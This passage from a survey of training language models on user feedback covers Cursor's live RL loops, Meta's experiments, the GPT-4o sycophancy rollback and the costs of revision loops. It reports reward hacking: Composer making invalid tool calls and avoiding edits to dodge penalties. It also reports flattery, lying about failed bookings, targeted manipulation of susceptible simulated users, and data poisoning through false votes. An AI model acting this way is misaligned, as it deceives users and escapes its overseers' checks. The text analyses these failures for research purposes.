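The method for user replies adapts SDPO, an earlier method that learns from error messages and the model's own successful attempts. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) reported in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* that SDPO raised a model's accuracy on programming problems to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO.

In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) pointed out that these models had trained on the same problems they were tested on, with only some of the test cases held back. They repeated the experiment with separate problems for training and testing. Accuracy on the new problems rose by 2.6 to 4.9 points with GRPO, depending on the model, and fell by 0.5 to 9.9 points with SDPO.

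Training with SDPO also reduced accuracy outside the training subject. After Qwen3-8B was trained on chemistry questions, its accuracy rose from 41% to 78% in chemistry but fell from 59% to 47% in physics. With GRPO, chemistry accuracy reached only 69%, but physics accuracy stayed about the same, at 60%.

One possible cause is that self-distillation trains models to express less doubt. Hübotter and colleagues considered it an advantage that SDPO's answers were less than a third as long as GRPO's and contained far fewer phrases like "wait". But models often use such phrases when checking their work, and *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) concludes that suppressing them too much can make reasoning substantially worse, even if the model trains only on correct solutions.

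The experiments with user conversations measured progress on separate benchmarks, so the overlap between training and test problems doesn't affect their results. Qwen3-4B's decline in mathematics and coding could still be a mild case of the same damage.

### Notes the model can consult

A system can avoid this kind of damage by saving the feedback as text instead of changing the weights. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (Gallego, 2026), a model has a folder of notes that it can list, read and edit. A judge with a private grading rubric criticises each piece of writing, and the model turns the criticism into a general rule and saves it. Before a new task, the model looks at the file names and opens the notes that seem relevant.

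In one example, the judge criticises the second paragraph for lacking synesthetic language, which mixes the senses. The note is an instruction to prioritise such language, like "colors that sound". A raw record of the criticism would not help much with a different text.

Gallego tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro 15 writing tasks each, with three related tasks in each of five categories. Each category had its own rubrics. After two rounds of feedback, the models' first drafts matched or beat answers that the same models had criticised against the rubric and rewritten. Rewriting every answer typically takes two or three times as many tokens, whereas reading a note adds few.

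In a longer run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did 12 tasks from different categories in random order. It scored 0.78 with feedback and notes and 0.52 without either, and finished with eight files. The comparison doesn't show whether notes work better than other ways of storing the same feedback, because the baseline received no feedback. The later tasks also used the same rubrics as the earlier ones, so a rule learned from one task was almost certain to apply to the next.

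The notes last as long as the folder does and affect anyone whose assistant uses it. The system has no procedure for forgetting, and Gallego expects that choosing files by name will become difficult with thousands of them. A note has no effect if the model never opens it. Rules can also be too general. For example, advice to mix the senses, saved under a name like "writing_notes", would spoil a legal letter if the model applied it there.

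### Training on lessons from use

Notes take up room in the context, which limits how many the model can use at once. Online experiential learning, from Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, periodically moves them into the weights:

1. The system records what the model does in use and what happens as a result.
2. The model goes through these records and writes a list of general lessons, $e$.
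3. The model produces responses to recorded situations without the lessons. It trains to match the token probabilities of a frozen copy that has them in its context.
4. The developers release the updated model, collect new records and repeat the process.

The third step is again self-distillation, but it uses the list $e$ in place of a user's reply. Nobody has to supply a score or a label.

The experiments used two simple puzzles whose rules the models had to discover. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a small grid without falling into a hole, and in Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target. The table shows how often models solved new puzzles in the first round.

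| Puzzle and model | Source of help | Solved with help in the context | Solved after training, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | None | 7.5% | – |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | Raw records | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | Extracted lessons | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | None | 7.3% | – |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | A larger model's lessons | 18.0% | 22.7% |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | Its own lessons | 23.8% | 31.1% |

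Training on raw records brought almost no improvement, so writing general lessons was essential. The small model learned more from its own lessons than from a larger model's, perhaps because the larger model's strategies were too difficult for it. Models did better when trained on the lessons than when given them in context. Further rounds brought more gains, and by the third round, Qwen3-1.7B's responses in Frozen Lake were about 30% shorter.

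The model's ability to follow unrelated instructions hardly changed. When the researchers instead trained it on answers written by the copy with the lessons, it got worse at following such instructions and solved fewer puzzles. DAgger relies on this same advantage of on-policy data.

The puzzles' rules never change, so a lesson from one grid is valid on every other. With real users, a lesson such as "Keep answers under 100 words" may be good for one customer and bad for the next, but training would apply it to both. The system also doesn't check whether its lessons are true before it trains on them.

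### Changing the weights for one problem

In test-time training, the system adapts the weights to the current problem. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) describes the core idea as treating each test case as its own learning problem. The changes can be temporary, as in the experiments of *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), where the weights return to their original values after each document.

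In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) update a model's weights while it searches for record-breaking solutions to scientific and engineering problems. Their system, TTT-Discover, picks a promising earlier solution, has the model try to improve it, scores the result with a program and trains the model on the score. One run consists of 50 training steps with 512 attempts each and costs about $500. At the end, the system returns the best solution, and the trained weights are no longer needed.

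Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but here only the best attempt counts. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

where $R$ is an attempt's score and a larger $\beta$ favours the highest scores more strongly. Suppose three attempts score 1, 2 and 3. Measured against their average, the middle one has an advantage of zero. With $\beta = 2$, and leaving out a penalty for drift, the three advantages are about −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60, so training discourages everything except the best attempt.

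With the open model gpt-oss-120b, TTT-Discover produced a program for one type of graphics chip that ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. It also improved the best known bound for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, from 0.380924 to 0.380876.

Overgeneralising does little harm in this setting because the model needs to solve only one problem. But the next user with a similar problem needs a new run unless someone has saved the solution. The later *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) reduces the computation needed for training by updating only a small model that suggests high-level changes, instead of the much larger one that writes the solutions.

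TTT-Discover needs scores that show gradual progress. With a pass/fail test, reinforcement learning has nothing to learn from until the first success. SDPO can start earlier because it also learns from error messages. Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on nine programming problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for independent sampling and 35.6% for a model that kept the feedback in its context.

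That context was full after about 1,000 attempts, and the system had to discard the oldest feedback. SDPO trained on the feedback after every 16 attempts, so the feedback didn't have to stay in the context. On the 321st attempt, SDPO solved one problem that neither of the other methods solved.

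## Training continuously on live users

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained their models on a fixed set of old conversations. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also used fixed data, but it predicts major gains from a live loop, in which a deployed model keeps learning from its own conversations. A company with a popular product can do this by releasing a model, recording how users react, training on their reactions and releasing the updated model. This resembles iterated RLHF with users in place of paid labellers, but most users are trying to get something done and aren't thinking about the quality of the training data.

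### Cursor Tab

Cursor is a code editor built around AI models. Its Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next and suggests it, and the programmer can press the Tab key to accept. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how the company behind Cursor trains the model on whether users accept its suggestions. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and users give feedback without extra effort.

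A bad suggestion distracts the programmer, and sometimes the model has too little information to make a good one. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a separate filter to hide suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted the Tab model itself to learn when to suggest nothing, so it made the reward depend on this choice.

In a simplified version, the model earns 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

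$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is above zero only when $p$ is greater than 25%, so a model that maximises its reward shows suggestions only above that threshold. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance earns −0.15. Developers can set any other threshold $\tau$ by using the rewards $1-\tau$ and $-\tau$. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model could jump to another part of the code.

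The model never has to state its estimate of $p$. Cursor trains it with a policy gradient, which raises the average reward $J$ by following

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

where $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is what the model does and $R$ is the reward. COACH uses the same kind of update, with a trainer's signal in place of $R$. Where users accept fewer than a quarter of the suggestions, the penalties outweigh the rewards and the model becomes less likely to suggest anything.

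The formula requires on-policy data, so after each update Cursor releases the new checkpoint to users and collects fresh data. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, enough time for about 25 to 33 million requests.

According to Jackson and colleagues, the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), and the main benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, users who had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions would now accept about 30 of 79, and reject 49 instead of 70.

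### Cursor Composer

Composer is Cursor's model for longer tasks, in which it reads files, runs commands and edits code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain how Cursor adapted the Tab loop to it:

1. The current checkpoint works for users, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions.
2. Cursor converts users' responses into rewards.
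3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The new checkpoint goes through a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, to check for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, which is short enough to keep the data on-policy or nearly so. The rewards are still noisy, and each update needs a lot of data.

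The live loop supplements a much larger training run in simulation. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on coding tasks in imitations of real Cursor sessions. But the person using a computer is harder to simulate than the computer itself. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano says models sometimes detect that an environment is fake and try tricks to get a better reward.

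Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which assigns users to versions at random. It reports that the agent's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor's post gives no margins of error, so it is hard to judge how reliable the two smaller changes are.

Cursor also reported two exploits. The first involved the tool calls Composer makes to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Although the discarded examples had no direct effect on training, penalties for failed attempts with valid calls made such attempts less likely, which presumably shifted probability towards invalid calls. Cursor fixed this by counting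 invalid calls as negative examples.

In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward came from the edits it made, and a bad edit could bring a penalty, but it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Asking is often the right thing to do, though this reward never gave the model a reason to stop asking and start editing. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward.

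Both exploits let the model avoid a penalty by not doing the work. The Tab reward deliberately allows something similar, because showing nothing is often best for the user. Composer's user had asked for work, but the reward didn't penalize the model for not doing it.

### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, including the way the system collects data and turns it into rewards. But they argue that cheating is also easier to catch. In a simulation, a cheating model gets a higher score. Real users want to get things done and are less forgiving, so every attempted exploit in effect helps developers find a flaw in the system.

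They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. Reward hacking happens when the reward doesn't capture what users want. Their example of the questions also supports the argument only weakly, because they say they made the discovery through monitoring rather than user complaints.

Monitoring also catches problems in simulated training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says that during this training, the model began to leave long chains of thought in code comments or to use only the terminal. The team noticed these habits and occasionally added rewards to correct them. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that the next model was more prone to reward hacking on artificial tasks, and that Cursor used monitoring tools to find these problems.

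Better evidence for the argument comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained the model mainly against a reward model built on annotators' preferences, with conversations from recent users as prompts. After the launch, Meta ran a seven-day A/B test of each new version. Seven of the eight versions tested increased both how regularly people used the characters (by up to 8.8%) and how much active users engaged with them (by up to 19.4%).

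Version 12 was the exception. The reward model scored it higher than the previous version on 70.7% of prompts from users, a higher rate than for the successful versions. But in the live test, regular use hardly changed and the amount of engagement fell by 2.9%, which showed that version 12 had been over-optimised for the reward model. Prompts from internal testers also gave a warning sign, as the reward model scored version 12 higher on only 43.7% of them. The team has since tried to keep the rate on user prompts below 65%.

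Version 12 failed the test because users didn't like it any better, but an exploit that users like can pass. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's assistant partly on the heart emojis that users attach to messages. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, and its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users gave hearts to ten earlier models. They then trained three versions of the assistant, giving predicted hearts a different weight in each. The table compares the two heart-trained versions with the baseline.

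| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts in the A/B test | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to end conversations. In one example, a high-scoring reply to a user's greeting said that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in every turn. Han and colleagues found the goodbyes by reading the model's messages, while the A/B test showed a clear success.

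The goodbyes probably explain little of that success. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. If the same was true in the test, the extra goodbyes accounted for about 7% of the additional hearts. The messages also became more cheerful, which may explain much of the rest. Users may have preferred the new tone, but the helpfulness score suggests they also got worse answers.

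### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar conflict between approval and quality affected ChatGPT in April 2025, when it had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI began releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

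The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had found each change beneficial on its own. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Increasing the weight on user ratings can make training favor a flattering answer over an honest one, even if the rewards themselves stay the same. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the reward from ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings reward is multiplied by a weight of 0.3 and added to the main reward, the honest answer scores higher, 0.95 to 0.87. With a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.14 to 1.10.

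After reviewing the model, OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it, so the company gave these results more weight than the testers' impressions. The testers hadn't specifically identified sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process measured it, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time.

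By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Cursor's argument fails here because users liked the flattery that exploited the reward. The A/B tests relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they shared the new reward's bias. The tests could have caught a model that users disliked, but flattery raises both the reward and the test results. Detecting it required a standard that didn't depend on what users liked, and the expert testers had one.

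Feedback from live users eventually helped, since it was among the signals OpenAI watched over the weekend, but by then the update had reached everyone. A loop that releases a checkpoint every five hours would have released about nine more in two days, each trained on reactions to a flattering model.

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give far more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also planned to let users choose from several default personalities. Its later account added changes to the release process. Problems with a model's behaviour can now block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and hands-on testing counts for more. OpenAI also promised evaluations for sycophancy, an optional early testing phase for some releases, and announcements of even subtle updates.

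Long-term satisfaction is harder to use as a reward because it arrives late and depends on many messages. Han and colleagues found that signals such as whether users return can be much harder to predict from individual answers than heart reactions. A person who enjoys constant agreement may also stay satisfied for a long time.

### Manipulating susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how far such a loop might go, using simulated users because an experiment with real ones would have been costly and could have raised ethical problems. The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model. It also played the users and rated the answers, except in one setting, where GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings. After each round, the researchers trained the assistant on its best- and worst-rated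 conversations and repeated the process.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip for the user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the problem, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users wanted approval for things such as drug use or violence, and the model learned to encourage them.

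In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. The researchers then repeated the therapy setting with only a small share of susceptible users, whose background descriptions hinted at their susceptibility. Even when this share was 2%, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving the others appropriate advice.

The small share offers little protection because the model can treat the two groups differently. If a fraction $g$ of users are susceptible, the average reward is

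$$J = g\,J_{\text{susceptible}} + (1-g)\,J_{\text{others}}$$

When the conversation reveals which group a user belongs to, the model can maximise approval in each group separately. If manipulation raises approval from 50% to 90% among the 2% of users who are susceptible to it, overall approval rises by 0.8 percentage points, and an A/B test would show a slight improvement.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users. Adding safety data didn't help much, even when it made up three quarters of the training mix. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This reduced some harmful behaviour, but in the booking setting the model switched from claiming false successes to deceptively steering users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

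The simulations show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't measure how often real users would reward it. Williams and colleagues designed the settings to make exploitation likely, and they call one setting unrealistic. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) studied real participants in the United States, Britain and India who discussed public policy, finance or health with a model. It measured how often the model used manipulative techniques and whether participants' beliefs and decisions changed. Such tests could show whether a new checkpoint manipulates people more than the last, if the participants include the kinds of users it might target.

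### Deliberately false feedback

Users can also mislead the model on purpose. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker with an ordinary account, who can write prompts and vote on answers but can't edit the answers or access the training system. They trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on ordinary feedback mixed with simulated votes from this attacker.

With 200 false examples in a set of 2,000, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before. For invented financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check for regressions would probably have missed the attack.

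The absolute number of false examples mattered more than their share of the data. A hundred were enough for a clear effect, and even when they were mixed with 10,000 ordinary examples, the model chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the false votes all push the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback concerns other things and doesn't counteract them. A larger user base might therefore offer less protection than expected. But Cursor's loops use far more than 10,000 examples, so the result may not hold at that scale.

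The attack was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. It repeated false facts in only 16% of answers, even when half of 10,000 examples were false. Insecure programming patterns spread more easily and appeared in 60% of its solutions after training on the smaller set, perhaps because the model could already produce them and training only had to make them more likely. The effects were far smaller with DPO than with the main training method. Commercial systems may also filter votes in ways the researchers couldn't test.

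### Consent and privacy

A live loop needs records of what users wrote and how they reacted. Each training example for Meta's heart predictor could include up to ten turns of a conversation. Someone who taps a heart may not expect the preceding messages to become training data. Nie and colleagues automatically check conversations for identifying information before annotators or training systems receive them.

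Stored records can also leak. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that an attacker copied records of Cursor's agent sessions from storage the company shared with a supplier. The records came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, and some, from fewer than 0.01% of customers, contained passwords or keys. The attacker used these to get into other Cursor systems, then placed a tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace on 29 October 2026, and up to 5,000 users received it.

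Control of the data may also change when a company is acquired. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had finished acquiring it. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes an internal inquiry that began before the deal closed.

Opting out of training doesn't necessarily keep data on the user's computer. According to Playtech.ro's *Grok Build a încărcat codul complet al utilizatorilor în cloud*, an independent researcher found that SpaceX's coding tool Grok Build uploaded entire projects, including passwords that users had deleted from their code. It did this even when users had refused to let the company keep their data for training. Elon Musk promised to delete the uploads. Deleting such data is much harder once a model has trained on it, because developers can't simply remove one user's contribution from the weights.

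## What the loops cost and when to stop them

Training on users' reactions is done once for everyone who uses the next checkpoint. A loop that revises individual answers has to run again for every request, and generating the extra drafts is only part of the work.

### Tokens, waiting and human time

Providers usually charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. Suppose a request has 500 tokens, each answer 1,000 and each critique 500, and the model rereads the whole history before every critique and revision. Ten rounds then produce 16,000 tokens of output but require 170,500 tokens of input. Twenty rounds roughly double the output to 31,000 tokens but almost quadruple the input to 640,500.

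Caching makes rereading much cheaper, because the provider can reuse its earlier processing of text that hasn't changed. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Yang and colleagues give peak rates of 30 cents per million new input tokens, 0.6 cents per million cached ones and 120 cents per million output tokens. At these rates, the ten rounds cost 7.0 cents without caching and about 2.5 cents if every repeated token comes from the cache.

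Even with a cache, each new token takes more computation as the context grows. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) argues that models can't reason for weeks unless the computation per new token stays bounded. Summarising old text keeps it bounded, but computation jumps each time the model writes a summary. A revision loop can also drop its history. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) describes a loop in which the model works from the task, the previous output and the feedback on it. In the paper's coding experiment, token use and monetary cost grew about linearly over ten rounds.

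Writing a critique or choosing between answers can cost as much as writing another answer. In development tests by Yang and colleagues, one critique used 58,173 output tokens, nearly all of them on reasoning, to produce 255 characters of feedback. At DeepSeek's rate this would cost 7 cents, while a complete answer from V4.1 Flash to a competition mathematics problem cost 5.1 cents on average. When the researchers limited critiques to an eighth or a sixteenth of the allowance for an answer, the model stopped in the middle of its reasoning and gave no verdict.

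Two methods can use the same number of tokens but keep the user waiting for very different times. Six independent answers take about as long as one if there is enough hardware to generate them at the same time, but a sixth revision can't start until the fifth is finished.

Human time is usually the most expensive part of a loop. Hammar and colleagues measured costs of 0.25 to 1 cent per round with three inexpensive models. If a reviewer earns 60 dollars an hour and reads a draft in 30 seconds, the check costs 50 cents, as much as 50 to 200 rounds. It makes sense to run cheap automatic checks before a person sees the draft, although one remark from the user may supply information that no number of automatic rounds could.

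### Paying once or on every query

The developers of TPO, which rewrites answers under the guidance of a reward model, compared its cost with that of preference training, using the same 70-billion-weight model and the same reward model for both. They estimated that training with DPO on 64,000 examples took 72,840 petaFLOPs (a petaFLOP is $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations) and that TPO takes about 9.3 petaFLOPs per query. The costs break even at

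$$\frac{72{,}840}{9.3} \approx 7{,}800 \text{ queries}$$

One query takes about 0.013% of the training computation, slightly more than the "less than 0.01%" the developers reported. A 1,000-token answer from a trained model of this size takes roughly 0.14 petaFLOPs, and counting this raises the break-even point only slightly, to about 7,950 queries. The training estimate apparently leaves out the five answers per prompt that the developers generated to build the training data, and including them would raise the break-even point further.

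Cursor Tab receives 400 million requests a day, so it reaches the break-even point of 7,800 requests in about two seconds. Training is clearly cheaper at that scale. A researcher with 500 prompts would never break even, and a company whose customers each want a different style might not either, because each customer would need a separate training run.

The calculation compares costs, not answer quality. TPO raised the untrained model's Arena-Hard score to 69.7, while DPO training raised it to 50.4. A service can also combine them, since TPO improved models that had already had preference training.

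### SELF-POT

SELF-POT, the benchmark Yang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, counts every model call, including those for critiques, plans and selection. It has 350 tasks: 60 competition mathematics problems, 100 programming problems, 160 workflows in simulated apps and 30 command-line tasks. The researchers finalized the tasks before running any of the methods on them.

They tested five cheaper models: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3-Next-80B, GLM-5, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.5. Claude Opus 5.5, answering once, served as the stronger reference. Each cheaper model also answered once, and the researchers compared this with three ways of using more computation:

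- **Two attempts.** In programming, the system keeps the program that passes more of the examples published with the problem. In mathematics it takes a majority vote, which with two answers just means keeping the first usable one.
- **Three attempts and a judge.** The same model reads all three answers and picks one.
- **Revision.** The model criticises its answer and rewrites it if the critique finds a fault.

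An agent can't simply discard a failed attempt, because its actions may already have changed something. For the workflows and command-line tasks, the models therefore compared two or four plans and carried out only one. They reviewed their progress after every two steps instead of revising. Only V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-Next tried revision, because the other models' context windows were too small to hold both a full answer and a full critique.

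The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a single attempt by the same models.

| Tasks | Two attempts or plans | Three attempts (or four plans) and a judge | Revision or periodic review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.7 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Programming | +6.2 | −8.6 | −0.5 |
| App workflows | −4.2 | −4.6 | −7.2 |
| Command line | 0.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 |

The loss in programming occurred even though three attempts were more likely than one to include a correct program, because the system often failed to submit the correct one. GLM-5 wrote at least one correct program for 88 of the 100 problems but got credit for only 55. In 27 of the 33 lost cases, the judge made no usable choice, so the system submitted nothing.

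Yang and colleagues then applied other selection rules to the same saved programs. The table combines all five models.

| How the system chooses a program | Correct submissions out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Single attempt, no choice | 419 |
| Judge, with no submission if judging fails | 376 |
| Judge, with the first finished program if judging fails | 437 |
| Most published examples passed | 453 |

Falling back on a finished program when judging failed turned the loss of 8.6 points into a gain of 3.6, at no extra cost. Choosing programs by the published examples instead of a judge raised the gain to 6.8 points and cut costs by 12% to 49%, depending on the model. The saved programs included a correct one in 457 cases, and choosing by examples found one in nearly all of these cases. In the 98 cases with both correct and incorrect programs, choosing by examples gave 94 correct submissions, compared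 with 78 for the judge with the fallback.

Calling the judge only when several programs passed equally many examples gave 452 correct submissions, one fewer than taking the earliest of the tied programs. Such ties were common, but in 426 of 465 all the tied programs were correct, so the judge's choice could not affect correctness.

Mathematics problems don't come with examples to run. From 292 saved sets of three answers, the judge with the fallback chose 186 correct answers and a majority vote chose 182. The difference could easily be due to chance, and voting cost 12% to 21% less.

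Periodic self-review did the most damage in the app workflows. V4.1 Flash completed 78 of 160 without it and 55 with it. With self-review, the model completed 11 workflows it had failed without it, but failed 34 it had completed. The cause isn't known because the researchers followed the test's rules against inspecting individual runs. The results for comparing plans are less informative, because some models hardly got that far. MiniMax M2.5 failed at the planning or selection stage in 159 of the 160 workflows.

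Giving a cheaper model more computation seldom made it better value than the stronger model. On the mathematics problems, V4.1 Flash got 46 of 60 right at 5.1 cents per problem, and 52 right at 17.6 cents with three attempts and a judge. Claude Opus 5.5 got 57 right at 10.3 cents. Each correct answer beyond the first 46 therefore cost about $1.25 with three attempts and a judge, and about $0.28 with Opus. At DeepSeek's off-peak rate, which is about half the peak rate, three attempts and a judge cost 8.8 cents per problem, which is less than Opus, but they were still less accurate.

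V4.1 Flash solved 99 of 100 programming problems in single attempts at 1.3 cents each, so a loop was unnecessary. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93 at 2.8 cents each, or 99 after the researchers added a missing software library to the grading system. But in the app workflows, Opus completed 148 of 160 tasks and V4.1 Flash at most 82. Each method ran only once per task, so differences of a few tasks mean little.

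### One long attempt or several short ones

Revision brought little in SELF-POT, but working in sequence had a strong advantage in the earlier paper *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025). Five open models received the same token budget either for independent attempts or for steps that each continued from the previous ones. The sequential version did better in 43 of 45 combinations of model, test and number of steps. The largest difference was on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six successive steps and 30.0% with six independent attempts.

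A limit on length probably explains much of this advantage. Each step or independent attempt could use at most 4,096 tokens, which is very little for competition mathematics. In Yang and colleagues' development tests, V4.1 Flash's longest single solution had 94,834 tokens. A model working in sequence can continue an unfinished solution in the next step, but independent attempts all run into the same limit. So the sequential version may have done better partly by finishing its first solution rather than by correcting it. The advantage was usually smaller on science questions, where Kimi-K2 gained only one to three points.

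The budgets were also not fully equal. Sharma and Chopra matched the number of tokens the models could generate, but a sequential model also has to process its earlier steps as input. With six steps of 4,096 tokens, this can add more than 61,000 input tokens.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. The models had budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per task, depending on the test, counting input, output and reasoning tokens together. The researchers compared spending the whole budget on one long run with splitting it between ten shorter ones.

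| Test | One long run | Ten shorter runs | Total tokens from which ten runs do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medicine) | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Splitting the token budget across several runs helped most on questions the models answered without tools. On the other tests, a run had to be long to achieve much, so short runs were a poor use of tokens until the total budget was very large.

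These figures favour parallel runs because they count ten runs as a success if any one succeeds. A real system would have to find the successful run, a step that often failed in SELF-POT's programming tasks.

On all five tests, newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten shorter runs than with one long run, though the sample had only 12 problems. Newer models seem to make better use of a long run, so independent attempts add less. This fits the argument in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* that further progress depends on spending more computation on individual answers.

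Differences in outside feedback may explain much of the remaining disagreement. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and, in one version, told them whether each was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission raised the share of questions with at least one right answer by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and by 9.3 without it. In SELF-POT, the models had little new information to use when revising. They received none in mathematics, and in programming they could already run the published examples during the first attempt.

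### Switching from revising to starting again

A system can also mix the two approaches. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) begins with four independent answers and revises each one until a revision changes nothing. It then sets that answer aside and starts a new attempt from scratch in its place. When the budget runs out, it takes a majority vote.

The revision step $F$ has no randomness, because its prompt depends only on the question and the latest answer $y$, and the model always picks the most probable token. If a revision reproduces the answer exactly, so that $F(y) = y$, every later revision will do the same. Further revision with this prompt is then pointless, though the answer may still be wrong.

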